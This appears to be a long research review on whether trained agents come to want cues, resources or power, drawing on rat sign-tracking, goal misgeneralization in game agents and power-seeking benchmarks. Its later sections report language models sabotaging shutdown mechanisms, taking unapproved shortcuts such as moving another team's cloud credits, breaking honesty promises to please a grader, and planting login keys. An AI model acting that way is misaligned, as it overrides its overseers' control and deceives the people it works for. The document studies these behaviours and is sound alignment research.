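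There is little evidence about what an animal does for a wanted cue when neither the cue nor anything connected with it is present. In the nose-poke test, the lever is absent when the rat pokes, but it was there a few seconds earlier. Warlow and colleagues left a longer gap. They put rats that had been attracted to the shock rod into new chambers without it, where poking one hole produced 4 seconds of a sound that had accompanied the rod. The rats poked more than three times as much for this sound as for one they had heard in their home cages. Since there was no rod to attract them, this looks like seeking something absent.

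The replication weakens that reading. Nguyen and Berridge's rats also poked more on the day they could hear the rod's sound, but they used the useless hole as much as the working one, with one group averaging 6.5 pokes in each. Rats that wanted the sound and knew how to get it should have favoured the hole that produced it. These rats seem to have heard the sound, become excited and poked at whatever was there. They had only one 30-minute session to learn, though, so they may have wanted the sound without having learned how to get it.

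In a sharper experiment, rats would first learn which of two holes brings out a lever that has never come with food. The experimenter would then pair the lever with food somewhere else and return the rats to the holes, with both disconnected so that the lever never appeared and couldn't reinforce poking. If these rats went straight to the correct hole more often than rats whose lever had never signalled food, they would be using what they knew about the hole to pursue a lever they had come to want only after learning about the hole.

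Even that would fall well short of what the planning argument describes. Rats in these experiments work for the next few seconds of a cue. The experiments don't show rats making sure that the lever will be available tomorrow, or saving something they could use to get it later. But the rats mostly had no chance to do either, since a chamber with two holes has no switch to guard and nothing to store.

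### The same attachment in a better planner

A defender of the planning reading can reply that these limits are specific to the rat. Perhaps the rat wants its lever enough to secure it but can't work out how. An animal that had the same want but could think further ahead might behave very differently.

Suppose an agent can spend today either doing a job it values at 1 or getting control of the switch for a green light that people will otherwise turn off every evening. It values each evening with the light on at 0.3. If it looks only one evening ahead, the switch is worth 0.3, so it does the job. If it looks ten evenings ahead and counts them equally, the switch is worth 3, so it pursues the switch. Its attachment to the light is the same in both cases, and would look equally harmless in any test that lasted one evening.

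A wanted cue, such as a green light, can steer flexible pursuit only if the agent's planning assigns value to it. In Lesaint and colleagues' model of rats, the lever's learned value affects the choice of the next action but not planning. With a longer planning horizon, the modelled rat would get better at finding food and would still be drawn to the lever whenever it saw one, but it would never plan to reach one. An agent built differently might use its learned values to judge the futures it imagines, and would then score futures with more green light higher. We can't tell from the rat experiments which arrangement a trained network will have.

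Better planning might also work against the attachment. *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control* reports that stimulating a pathway from the front of the cortex to the thalamus made a food lever less reinforcing for sign-trackers. The result concerns one pathway rather than planning in general, but it shows that the brain can reduce this kind of wanting. A craving can set the goal of a plan, as when a smoker who has run out crosses town at midnight for cigarettes, but the same smoker, when trying to quit, may plan a longer route home to avoid the shop.

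## What trained AI agents have come to pursue

Studies of rats can't show what a trained network will pursue, but researchers can test this by training a network, changing its surroundings and observing what it does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this with small agents in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After each change, the agents still moved around skilfully but pursued something other than what training had rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Large language models have since shown stranger attachments, and several teams have tested whether those models seek resources or resist shutdown.

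### Keys, coins and corners

In the game Keys and Chests, an agent moves around a maze. When it touches a key, the key goes into an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. Reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, and then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

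The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally the key icons in its inventory distracted it, and it spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

These detours leave the agent worse off, because later rewards count for less. Suppose a maze has eight keys and four chests, each spare key takes 10 steps to fetch, and each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value. Fetching the four spare keys first delays the last chest by 40 steps, which lowers its value from 1 to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67.

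Defenders of all three readings can claim this result. On the convergent-drive reading, keys are a simple resource. The agent needed one for every chest in every maze, and it came to want keys for their own sake, as a miser wants money. On the scattered-attachments reading, the agent came to want a small picture that had come before reward in one game. Its attempts to pick up the inventory icons favour this reading, since the icons stand for keys it already has, and an agent that wanted keys as a resource would have no reason to pursue them.

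The weakest of the three claims is that the agent was planning, and was carrying out what had been a good plan in training, when there was always another chest to open. An agent that planned would have stopped collecting keys once it had one for every remaining chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the attachment, that an agent succeeds at collecting keys more often than at opening chests, so keys are easier to learn to pursue.

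In the other games, the agents became attached to things that aren't resources. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still attracted it a little. Another agent was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. A third agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, went to a yellow gem rather than a red line 89% of the time.

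The CoinRun agent seems to have had two different proxies. Its critic, the part that predicts reward, gave the highest values to screens where the agent was at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. Its actor, the part that chooses moves, went right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place its critic valued most. In a simple network, as in rats, what is pursued can therefore differ from what is predicted to bring reward, and inspecting only the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of where the agent was going.

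### How easily the proxies go away

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. This counts against Turner's argument that training will make agents want power, which assumes that training seldom teaches an agent when power is useless. If a few tasks in a hundred made extra computing time useless and penalized its use, that might be enough to keep agents from wanting it in general.

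The agent's habit of heading for the corner instead of the cheese was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, probably because going there still brought it close to the cheese. In CoinRun, by contrast, running to the end of a level with the coin elsewhere could earn nothing. Renting slightly too many computers is more like going to the corner, since the mistake costs little each time.

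Langosco and colleagues also repeated their training with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights, and the agents behaved consistently across seeds. Rats differ even after identical training, partly because of their breeding and upbringing. Two runs of the same training program have far fewer sources of difference, because they share their network design, learning algorithm and games.

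This result only partly supports the scattered-attachments reading. The proxies varied from game to game, as the reading predicts, but they varied little within a game. How much AI agents differ in what they want may therefore depend mostly on how much their training differs, and language models that different companies train on similar coding and mathematics problems could end up with similar proxies. The game-playing agents were very small, and each learned a single game. They show that training can attach a network to a proxy, but not which proxies a model with a concept of power would favour.

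### Goblins

In November 2025, soon after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI checked its chatbot for verbal tics and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to an optional personality called Nerdy, for which OpenAI had instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

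ChatGPT's Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of its responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI found that a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had been rewarding mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without either word.

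The signal operated only when the Nerdy personality was on, but as mentions rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread the habit, because the company reuses some of its models' answers as training examples. When those answers mention goblins, the next round of training makes goblins more likely still. GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. The company also found the same kind of tic with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

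It isn't clear that the models wanted goblins. If they did, this would be good evidence for scattered attachments, because goblins are of almost no use to an agent. An animal that wants a cue approaches it and will work to get it. OpenAI doesn't report that its models steered conversations toward fantasy, preferred tasks that involved goblins or gave anything up for the chance to mention one. Reward strengthened a way of writing. A habit of writing that way can exist without any desire, and it explains everything the company saw.

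OpenAI says it had been giving high rewards to metaphors with creatures in general, so the models may have learned to mention trolls and raccoons directly. That makes these mentions weaker evidence of something broader than a habit with two words.

The way the goblin habit spread matters more for the convergent-drive reading than its content does. In the earlier calculations, a shared resource gained value by accompanying reward in many tasks. Goblins were rewarded under one personality and then appeared everywhere. A habit of requesting spare computing time could presumably spread the same way, from a few tasks where it was rewarded into a model's general behaviour and on to its successors, even if it had never been useful in general.

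### Wanting a good grade

Nearly all of a language model's reinforcement learning pairs reward with a grader, the automated process that evaluates the model's work. A model might come to pursue high scores from the grader more than success at any of the tasks.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a family of motives of this kind. "Fitness" here means whatever lets a pattern of thought survive training and influence the finished model. A reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current episode, the stretch of work that receives a single score. Another kind of agent cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, that depends on the action's return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that moment on.

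Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action in the task then has the same return, so these two agents behave alike. They can differ if developers also score individual steps. A deployment-seeker wants influence over what the AI does once people are using it, and will give up reward to get it.

Redwood Research argues that such motives are plausible because they are simple. Training reinforces a single goal that applies in every task in more situations than it reinforces a narrow one. An agent with some other long-term goal could also seek reward as a means to that goal, but it would need extra reasoning about when to stop. Training would never use that reasoning, so the agent might lose it. Redwood Research also says training could produce a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn high reward, which is close to the scattered-attachments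 reading. It doesn't regard any of these outcomes as certain.

Within training, a grader is as general as a cue can be, though elsewhere it may count as a local one. By the arithmetic for shared cues, it should gain far more value than the details of any one task, as long as the agent attends to what the grader approves of. The grader's presence alone is a much weaker predictor of reward, because graders also mark failures.

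Outside training and testing, though, there may be no grader at all. Savings remain useful to a person who moves to another country, but a grader's approval can't be exchanged for anything. Agents from several companies might all come to want good grades, and their wants would then converge on something that gives them no power. Neither the scattered-attachments reading nor the convergent-drive reading quite describes a proxy attachment that nearly all agents share.

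### Measuring it

A model that wants to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that wants to do what its developers intend, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

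The team ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The same trend appeared with morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. Training made comparatively little difference when the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership and didn't mention the grader. Models that had learned to cheat on tests were especially sensitive to the grader's preferences.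 In gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, training to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

These results look quite different from the goblin case. The copies learned a new fact about where reward would come from and changed what they did. They weren't repeating a rewarded action or imitating an example, because the invented documents described what the grader scores highly without showing any model acting on it. The nearest equivalent in the rat experiments is going to the food cup, which adjusted to changes in what the levers predicted faster than lever-pressing did. If the comparison holds, reinforcement learning was making o3 less like a sign-tracker.

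The results from Højmark and colleagues have several limits. The versions of o3 they tested had no safety training, unlike the models people use. All the tasks involved coding, where models get a great deal of reinforcement learning and can easily recognize tests and scores. They point out that a model might think about graders in tasks like these but ignore them in ordinary conversation, in which case even wanting the grade would depend on the setting. Their measure also can't show whether a model wants the grade for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as keeping developers from modifying the model.

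Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally. When Anthropic's researchers pushed against that representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

An agent that wants high scores and can plan has a reason to get control of whatever produces them. How much power it needs for that depends partly on how long it thinks its episode lasts. Redwood Research notes that an agent scored after one short job has no time to take over the world first, whereas an agent that treats its whole deployment as one episode might. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face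 in July 2026, they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked rather than steal the answer keys.

### Taking more than the job needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested directly for power-seeking by putting seven language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and giving each of them ten maintenance jobs in a row. Every job had an ordinary solution but also gave the model a chance to take more than the job required. For example, a model setting up remote login could add its own key so that it could get back in later. Each model went through the ten jobs ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

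Another language model read the records and flagged power-seeking in 51 jobs, or 1.82%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those, leaving 40, or 1.4%. Acquiring unnecessary resources averaged 0.87% and self-preservation 0.34%. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, much of which Azarm and colleagues attribute to confusion. The model could see the list of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it would start the next before anyone had assigned it.

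Two of the four sets of instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. An agent with a drive to survive should have grabbed more under threat. The rate was 1.00% with the threat alone and 2.00% without it. When the instructions warned that someone would check for shortcuts, the rate was 2.14% with or without the threat. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by working harder. At a pass rate of 69%, it said it would go back and fix some earlier failures to get above 70%. This was a plan to avoid termination by doing the job, but a model that simply treated 70% as a target would have done the same.

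Power-seeking was more common in the harder jobs, occurring in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This could be because models seek more power when they get stuck. But a job that takes 18 turns also offers 4.5 times as many chances to misbehave as one that takes four, so more opportunity might explain about half of the ninefold difference.

Together, these numbers show little sign of a drive for resources. But the jobs were short, and, as in the tests of excessive authority, a model had few chances to later use what it took.

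A better test is whether models still take things that can't help them, and *Instrumental Choices* includes such a test. Ten models worked on seven kinds of office and computing job, each in eight versions run three times, for a total of 1,680 trials. In one job, a team's cloud-computing budget is about to run out. The model can scale down services and ask for an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took shortcuts like the unapproved transfer in 86 trials (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

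The comparisons between versions, with 210 trials each, say more than the overall rate:

| Rule on the shortcut | Situation | Trials with shortcut |
|---|---|---:|
| Forbidden | Proper route works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | Proper route blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted | Shortcut helps | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Shortcut doesn't help | 0.5% |

The last two rows come close to testing whether an agent wants credits for their own sake or as a means to something else. In both, the models were free to take the shortcut but almost never did when it had no use. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have had no reason to leave them alone. In the records, reviewers also found that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the proper route first.

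This is evidence of a plan only in a thin sense, because the models used a forbidden means to finish their immediate task and the researchers found no direct evidence of longer-term scheming against users. The evidence against a drive is also limited. The 0.5% doesn't measure a want for resources alone, since some of the shortcuts involve resources but others involve overriding a maintenance control or keeping hidden notes. The 210 trials were also spread over ten models, so they could easily have missed a weak drive in one or two of them.

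These benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show how training changed them. The OLMo-3 experiment comes closer to showing this, but reinforcement learning caused only part of the early rise in power-seeking answers. Alparslan and colleagues measured a starting rate of 25.0%. An intermediate stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, raised the rate to 38.2%. Reinforcement learning then added only 8 points before the rate fell.

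Even those 8 points are doubtful, because the two language models that judged the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The later fall is better supported. In any case, the test scored what OLMo-3 wrote about imagined situations, and a model can write about escaping shutdown without wanting or planning to escape.

### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

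Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so a model that paused to save its answers counted as not complying. Each row below covers 1,000 trials.

| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---:|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
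| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The team attributes this to a conflict in the original instructions, which required the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without specifying which mattered more. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning cited a need to complete the task or save its progress. In 33% of its failures without a warning and 89% of the rarer failures with one, the reasoning also raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of their trials under each of the last three conditions.

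Of these results, the last row is the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because the model has no job left to protect. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still have a reason to resist. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate there is very probably below 0.3%. As the DeepMind team accepts, the model could still have a mild preference for staying on that a clear instruction overrides. Palisade Research's clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and in the DeepMind team's tests they worked less well than the team's own.

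These tests are hard to make unambiguous. In the Linux experiment, Azarm and colleagues sometimes interrupted a model with a security alert that told it to abandon its job and included a code the model had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, once asking for a signed message instead. The alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, as an impostor's would have. The models were disputing who had the authority to stop them, so their resistance can be explained without a drive or a plan.

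*SurvAIval* (2026) draws finer distinctions than earlier tests, sorting agents by whether they argue openly for staying on, stall, deceive, or interfere with the shutdown itself. It also records whether the shutdown still goes ahead, because an agent can object and then comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026) is designed to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. That could help identify a drive, which should appear whatever the agent's task.

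The DeepMind experiment led to an argument about whether a drive would add anything to the explanation. One commenter rejected ambiguity as the cause of the model's behavior, arguing that the model understands that a shutdown would stop it from finishing and gives way only because it cares even more about explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation built in by training. The investigator thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no need for the general kind, because a model that reasons this way about maths problems will reason the same way about larger tasks as it becomes more capable.

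The narrow kind of shutdown resistance is a plan for finishing a task, and it ended when the maths task did. That may be less reassuring than it sounds, because many jobs don't end. A model that runs a company's servers always has unfinished work to protect, so it could resist shutdown for as long as an agent that wanted to survive.

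## What each reading predicts and how to test it

The three readings of cue-wanting are hard to tell apart while an agent can still use what it gathers. Their predictions differ when resources are useless, when tasks are new, and when training or planning ability changes.

| Question | Scattered attachments | Convergent drive | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents with different training want the same things? | No, unless their training shared a cue | Yes, resources and control | No, but they pursue similar means |
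| Do they keep acquiring a resource that has become useless? | Only if it was a cue in their own training | Yes, even at some cost | No, once they know it is useless |
| Does the want carry over to new tasks? | Only where the old cue turns up | Yes, even if the resource looks different | The pursuit does, wherever the resource would help |
| What does more varied training do? | Adds more attachments | Strengthens the shared want | Changes what the power is for |
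| What does greater planning ability do? | Changes little about how much power they seek | Makes them better at getting power they already wanted | Turns harmless attachments into reasons to seek power |

More than one reading can be right about the same agent, as Turner suggests in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, so a good test has to measure how much each motive contributes.

### Agents with different histories

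*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing agents' wants. Brown and Young trained small networks to walk through mazes to an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object each. In a second stage, copies of those agents trained on one of eight objects, which produced another 96 agents. They then put every agent into mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs of each pair.

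Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, and some of the shapes and colours were new to all of them. Their choices were still consistent, and one score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs.

What the agents wanted depended on their training, which fits the scattered-attachments reading. But they also shared a bias toward shape, which generally influenced their choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. So agents may come to want the same thing only because their networks detect it easily. Agreement supports the convergent-drive reading only if the agents want something that is useful for getting other things, and a cross is not.

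On the planning reading, agents with different wants will often pursue the same resource, so a resource that can't help them is a much better test. The agents in Keys and Chests collected keys they couldn't use. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many training mazes must have too many keys to stop this. They built a similar game in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of training mazes with too many keys from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use until the share reached about 1 in 10.

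That is much more than the 2% that largely fixed the CoinRun agents. It makes Turner's argument about power somewhat more plausible, because training would need many tasks in which extra resources are useless. But the required share varies by game. About 1% was enough in another of the team's games, where a mouse had learned to go to a dish instead of the cheese.

The team also proved why training may not correct a proxy goal when few mazes distinguish it from the real goal. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and training stops once an agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If at most 2% of the mazes distinguish the two goals, an agent can fail all of them and still score well enough for training to stop.

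Developers can look for the exceptions instead of waiting for them to come up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that train more often on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When their most flexible method was given the exact best score, it prevented the problem at every nonzero share of exceptions they tried. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a maze with few chests, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short.

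A want that persists in a new task isn't necessarily general. In Brown and Young's experiment, agents still valued features of their first object after 3 million steps of training on a second, even when the second object didn't share those features. For the convergent-drive reading to hold, agents must also want the resource when it looks different. Someone who wants money will want foreign banknotes after learning that the local shops take them, but someone who is only attached to the first banknote he received has no reason to want them.

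### More variety and more foresight

Varied training can both add attachments and strengthen shared ones. Brown and Young found that agents whose two training objects had more distinct features later pursued a wider range of objects. But when both objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the second object's new feature less.

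In a simple version of the model that Brown and Young fitted to these results, training stops when an object's features add up to a value of 1, and the agent learns about shape and colour equally fast. Training on a red cross leaves "cross" and "red" at 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, it already values the object at 0.5, so the two features split the remaining 0.5 equally. "Cross" rises to 0.75 and "black" reaches only 0.25, though "black" would have reached 0.5 if the second object had been a black ring. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same numbers for a shared resource when an agent masters one task before starting the next.

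The full model allows agents to learn about some features faster than others. With 57 fitted parameters, it described the choices of 298 agents fairly well, including some trained with a distracting second object. A version that left out the order of the training stages did almost as well, so the order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to predict an agent's wants from its training. But Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once, and their objects weren't resources. They showed that a shared feature can block others in a network, but they didn't test whether a shared resource would do the same.

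The kind of variety that training adds also matters. Adding tasks in which computing time helps should strengthen an agent's want for it, while adding tasks in which it is useless should weaken that want. The readings' predictions differ most for the tasks in which it helps. On the planning reading, extra tasks may give an agent new ends, but computing time is worth getting only when it serves one of them.

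There is less evidence on planning ability. Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3 on the same 76 scenarios throughout the later stages of its training, which should have improved its reasoning. At the start of those stages, its answers showed power-seeking or related behaviour in 19 scenarios. By the end, they showed it in 9, made up of 6 of the original 19 and 3 others.

If better reasoning reliably turned a model's attachments into power-seeking, we would expect more new cases than that. But a model can get better at mathematics without planning further ahead for something it wants. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may simply narrow a model's behaviour around the ways of reasoning it rewards.

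A cleaner test would keep an agent's wants fixed and change only how far ahead it looks. Looking further ahead might still increase power-seeking only modestly in such a test. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best where agents could gain near-absolute power, and few experiments can recreate those conditions.

### A means that leads nowhere

An agent can want a means for its own sake without seeming to seek power at all. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy give a small example of this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent moves between three states:

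- The common state pays nothing. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step, and then reaches the means.
- The means costs 1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on, which always takes it to the end.
- The end pays a large reward, M, and then returns the agent to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible average.

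Now suppose developers train the agent with a proxy reward that is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 at the means. The agent gets a total proxy reward of 21 over 102 steps if it moves on, but 1 at every step if it stays at the means.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always moves on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy reward will go to the means and stay there forever, which gives it the lowest possible true reward. Staying is the better choice under the proxy as long as the reward at the means is above about 0.2, so it doesn't have to be 1.

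Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about this environment. They distinguish a state's reward from its value, which depends on the rewards an agent can expect from there onward. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end comes next. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is above 0 and at most 1. The theorem holds that however small β is, an agent that maximizes the proxy will average −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M at 20 and ε at 1/100, a β of about 0.06 is enough to trap the agent.

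The proof in the extended version of the paper assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a β of 0.1, M would have to exceed 900. The proxy that gives a reward of 1 at the means has a β of about 0.1, yet it traps the agent when M is only 20, so the proof's assumptions are stricter than necessary.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when it has highly rewarding states that the agent can't visit often. It must also have states that the agent can visit often and that lead to high rewards, but give well below average reward themselves.

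This kind of proxy can arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. In one of the paper's examples, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy, and her AI assistant concludes that she enjoys vegetables. If people compare single steps by what those steps will lead to, the standard learning method recovers value instead of reward, however much data it has. In the three-state example, even an M slightly above 1 would then trap the agent.

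The paper also describes an agent that learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function of this type. To finish the level, it had to cross a ladder and fetch a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The agent seems to be treating a means as an end, but it has hardly gained power by doing so.

Unlike the ladder, computing time is something an agent can accumulate. If its reward increases with every computer it controls, it has a reason to keep getting more, but if its reward comes from being in one place, it may stay there. An experiment that counts only how much an agent acquires could therefore miss a strong desire for a means to a goal.

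The same mechanism could also produce a false alarm. Suppose people want an agent to shut down and have trained a reward function that gives reward for steps toward shutdown. The agent might keep taking those steps without ever finishing, to keep earning reward. A shutdown test would record this as resistance, even though the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake.

The theorem applies only to the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. In their example the mistake is in the reward, whereas in Byrnes's account the learner comes to want the means even when the reward is correct.

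### An experiment with a shared resource

Researchers could test all three readings by training agents in mazes on tasks that share only a resource. Each agent would learn ten tasks. In each task, it would pick up a battery and carry it to a machine marked with that task's own symbol. It would receive a reward of 1 for doing so and lose 0.05 for every step. Different groups of agents would learn different sets of symbols, but all would need batteries.

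The agents would also see some mazes with a battery behind glass and no machine. A reward of 1 would follow with probability p, whatever the agent did. For different agents, p would be 10%, 50% or 90%. By the earlier calculation for shared cues, the battery's value should settle near p and each symbol's value near 1 − p.

The glass keeps the agents from learning whether fetching a battery brings reward in those mazes. All the groups would get the same practice at picking up batteries and would differ only in what a battery predicts. If the 90% group later put more effort into getting batteries than the 10% group, habit alone couldn't explain the difference.

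The main test would use mazes with a visible exit that gives a reward of 1, a battery off to one side and no machine. Leaving would end the run, so the agent couldn't save the battery for later. The agents would first need to practice using exits in mazes without batteries. If agents acted exactly on their learned values, one that valued a battery at 0.9 would walk up to 18 extra steps for it, and one that valued it at 0.1 would walk up to 2. Real agents probably won't match these numbers exactly, but the groups that value batteries more should still walk farther for them.

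A harder version would replace the battery with a fuel can. The agents would first see a few times that fuel cans also power the machines, then take the test with a useless one. The researchers should also record how long agents stay near a battery without picking it up, since an agent that wants a means can behave like the agent on the ladder.

To test planning, the researchers could add a search program that tries out routes in a copy of the maze and scores them with the agent's learned values. The program would look 1, 5 or 20 steps ahead without further training, so the agent's wants would stay the same. In some mazes, one of the agent's old symbols would be behind a door that a battery opens, and reaching the symbol would earn nothing. In matching mazes, the door would already be open.

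Each reading could fail:

- It would count against the convergent-drive reading if the 90% group ignored useless batteries as often as the 10% group did, or wanted batteries but not useless fuel cans.
- It would count against the scattered-attachments reading if agents that had learned different symbols all made long detours for useless fuel cans, and chose them over their own symbols.
- It would count against the planning reading if looking further ahead didn't make agents fetch more batteries to open the closed door, even though they readily went to the symbol when the door was open.

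If an agent takes detours for useless batteries, planning isn't the whole explanation. This wouldn't refute the planning reading, because an agent can both want batteries and plan with them. The search program also has a built-in link between wants and plans that a trained network might not have. A positive result would therefore show what happens when that link exists, but it wouldn't measure how often training creates it.

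The researchers should train several agents in each condition from different random starts, which Brown and Young didn't do. They should also report how many training mazes made batteries useless, because the results from Keys and Chests suggest that number could determine the outcome. A version for language models would need an invented resource, because a language model is trained on so much text about money and computing time that it might pursue either one for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

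### Tokens in the lever chamber

Pigeons in a token economy can spend what they earn, so it is hard to separate wanting a token from wanting what it buys. In a sign-tracking procedure, rats could see tokens that they can't spend. The tokens would be four levers with the same size and shape but different positions and lights. Each would come out for 8 seconds, and a reward would follow whatever the rat did:

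- The food lever would always come before a food pellet.
- The water lever would always come before a drink.
- The general lever would come before food on half its trials and water on the other half.
- The mixed-food lever would come before one of two kinds of food, equally often.

The mixed-food lever controls for uncertainty, which can make a cue more attractive. Its reward is as unpredictable as the general lever's but meets only one need. The rats would be both hungry and thirsty during training, and each lever's position and lights would vary from rat to rat.

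In the closest existing experiment, by Patitucci and colleagues, how a rat responded to one lever didn't predict how it responded to the other, so it would be best to compare the levers within each rat. Suppose a rat touches the food lever 60 times in a session and the water lever 20 times. If the general lever's pull is only the average of the two, the rat should touch it about 40 times. A number well above 60 would suggest that serving both needs adds to the lever's pull, provided that the mixed-food lever shows no similar increase.

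The rats would then get as much food and water as they wanted and could nose-poke for each lever, with no rewards. On Skinner's account of generalized reinforcers, the general lever should keep its appeal best when only one need has been met. If it also did so when both had been met, that would look more like a miser's desire for money.

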